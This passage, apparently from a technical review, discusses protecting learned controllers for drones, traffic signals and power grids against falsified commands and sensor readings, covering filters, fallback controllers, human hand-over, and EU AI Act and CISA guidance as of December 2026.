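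*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) tests a learned filter on one simulated quadcopter. The attacker overwrites the policy's commands in the drone's memory before they reach the motors, but does not change the sensor readings. The filter estimates the policy's original command from the drone's recent movements and commands, then sends a corrected command to the motors.

When the attacker corrupted one of the four commands, the filtered drone completed 95% of missions and never crashed. An ordinary learned controller completed about 40%, and one trained to resist sensor spoofing completed about 50%, which is further evidence that robustness to one kind of attack carries over poorly to another. When the attacker corrupted all four commands, mostly by smaller amounts, the filtered drone completed 67% of missions and crashed in 10%, while the other two controllers crashed every time.

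The tests did not cover false sensor readings, which could mislead the filter too because it relies on measurements of the drone's own movement. The filter is also a neural network, so it needs much the same testing as the policy it protects.

If each agent has its own filter, the filters may allow actions that are individually acceptable but harmful in combination. For example, ten solar inverters could each absorb a permitted amount of reactive power and together pull the local voltage too low.

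### Fallbacks and hand-over to people

A fallback controller takes over when the policy or its readings appear unreliable. It is usually simpler than the policy; for a traffic signal, it could be a fixed timing plan. CISA advises operators to make sure every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Chung and Zhang describe an earlier voltage-control scheme that calculates settings from past data and forecasts, but switches to local settings if it is compromised.

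Triggering the fallback may be easier for an attacker than misleading the policy, and more harmful. In the Cologne simulation, waits were longer under the fixed-time plan with no attack than under the learned signal during the worst attack from a single approach. If suspicious reports made the junction switch to that plan, the safeguard would cause more delay than the false reports. Actuated control based on the junction's own loop detectors would probably be a better fallback, because it would respond to real traffic and ignore the reports.

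In a team, switching one agent to its fallback controller also affects the others. If they never trained alongside a neighbour running its fallback, they may respond badly even though their own readings are correct. Engineers could prepare them by switching randomly chosen agents to their fallback controllers during training. Engineers also have to decide when the policy should resume control. If it resumes as soon as the readings look normal, an attacker can make the agent switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback.

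Handing control to a person works only if that person has the time and skill to act. CISA recommends limiting how much AI actively controls industrial equipment without a person involved. It also warns that staff who rely on AI can lose their manual skills, and that false alarms distract them. It advises training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

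A fleet can also send its human supervisors more requests for help than they can handle promptly, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. An attacker who could trigger requests from many controllers at once might create a similar backlog.

### Rules and guidance in December 2026

The EU AI Act's main duties for critical infrastructure do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, confirms that the amendment is in force. The leasing industry trade body Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

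The first date applies to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers will have to manage risks, test their systems, provide for logging and human oversight, and make the systems accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, security measures must address inputs designed to make a model err. Operators will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs and report serious incidents. For critical infrastructure, suppliers will assess their own compliance without an outside body.

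It is less clear which learned controllers count as safety components. Under the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for efficiency, automation or performance unrelated to safety do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier of a learned traffic signal could argue that it only reduces delay, since a conflict monitor prevents crossing streams of traffic from getting green lights at the same time. A regulator could reply that a failure might trap an ambulance in a queue. A voltage controller whose failure could black out a town would be harder to exclude.

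Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own sectors' laws. New aviation rules must take into account the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act does not cover AI used only for military purposes.

In its voluntary guidance, CISA advises operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs. Their contracts should require suppliers to explain what AI a product contains and should let the operator disable AI features under agreed conditions. Suppliers should also disclose any sign that the AI can take inappropriate action. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network over giving AI systems lasting access to that network. It also warns that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers plan. The attacks by Andam and colleagues are consistent with this concern, since they needed only a short recording. CISA also says that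 language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

Neither the Act nor CISA's advice on integrating AI explicitly requires testing a whole team of agents with falsified inputs. But the Act requires robustness to errors that arise from interaction with other systems, so an assessor could ask for such a test. The technical standards that should explain how to comply are late, which was one reason for the new dates. CISA asks operators to test for effects on safety and gives latency and compatibility with other equipment as examples.

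The findings of Li and colleagues suggest that a team test should falsify readings at single agents as well as at all of them. Testing each of the 67 speed-limit controllers near Nashville alone and in every pair would take 2,278 cases for each kind of false reading, which a simulator could manage.
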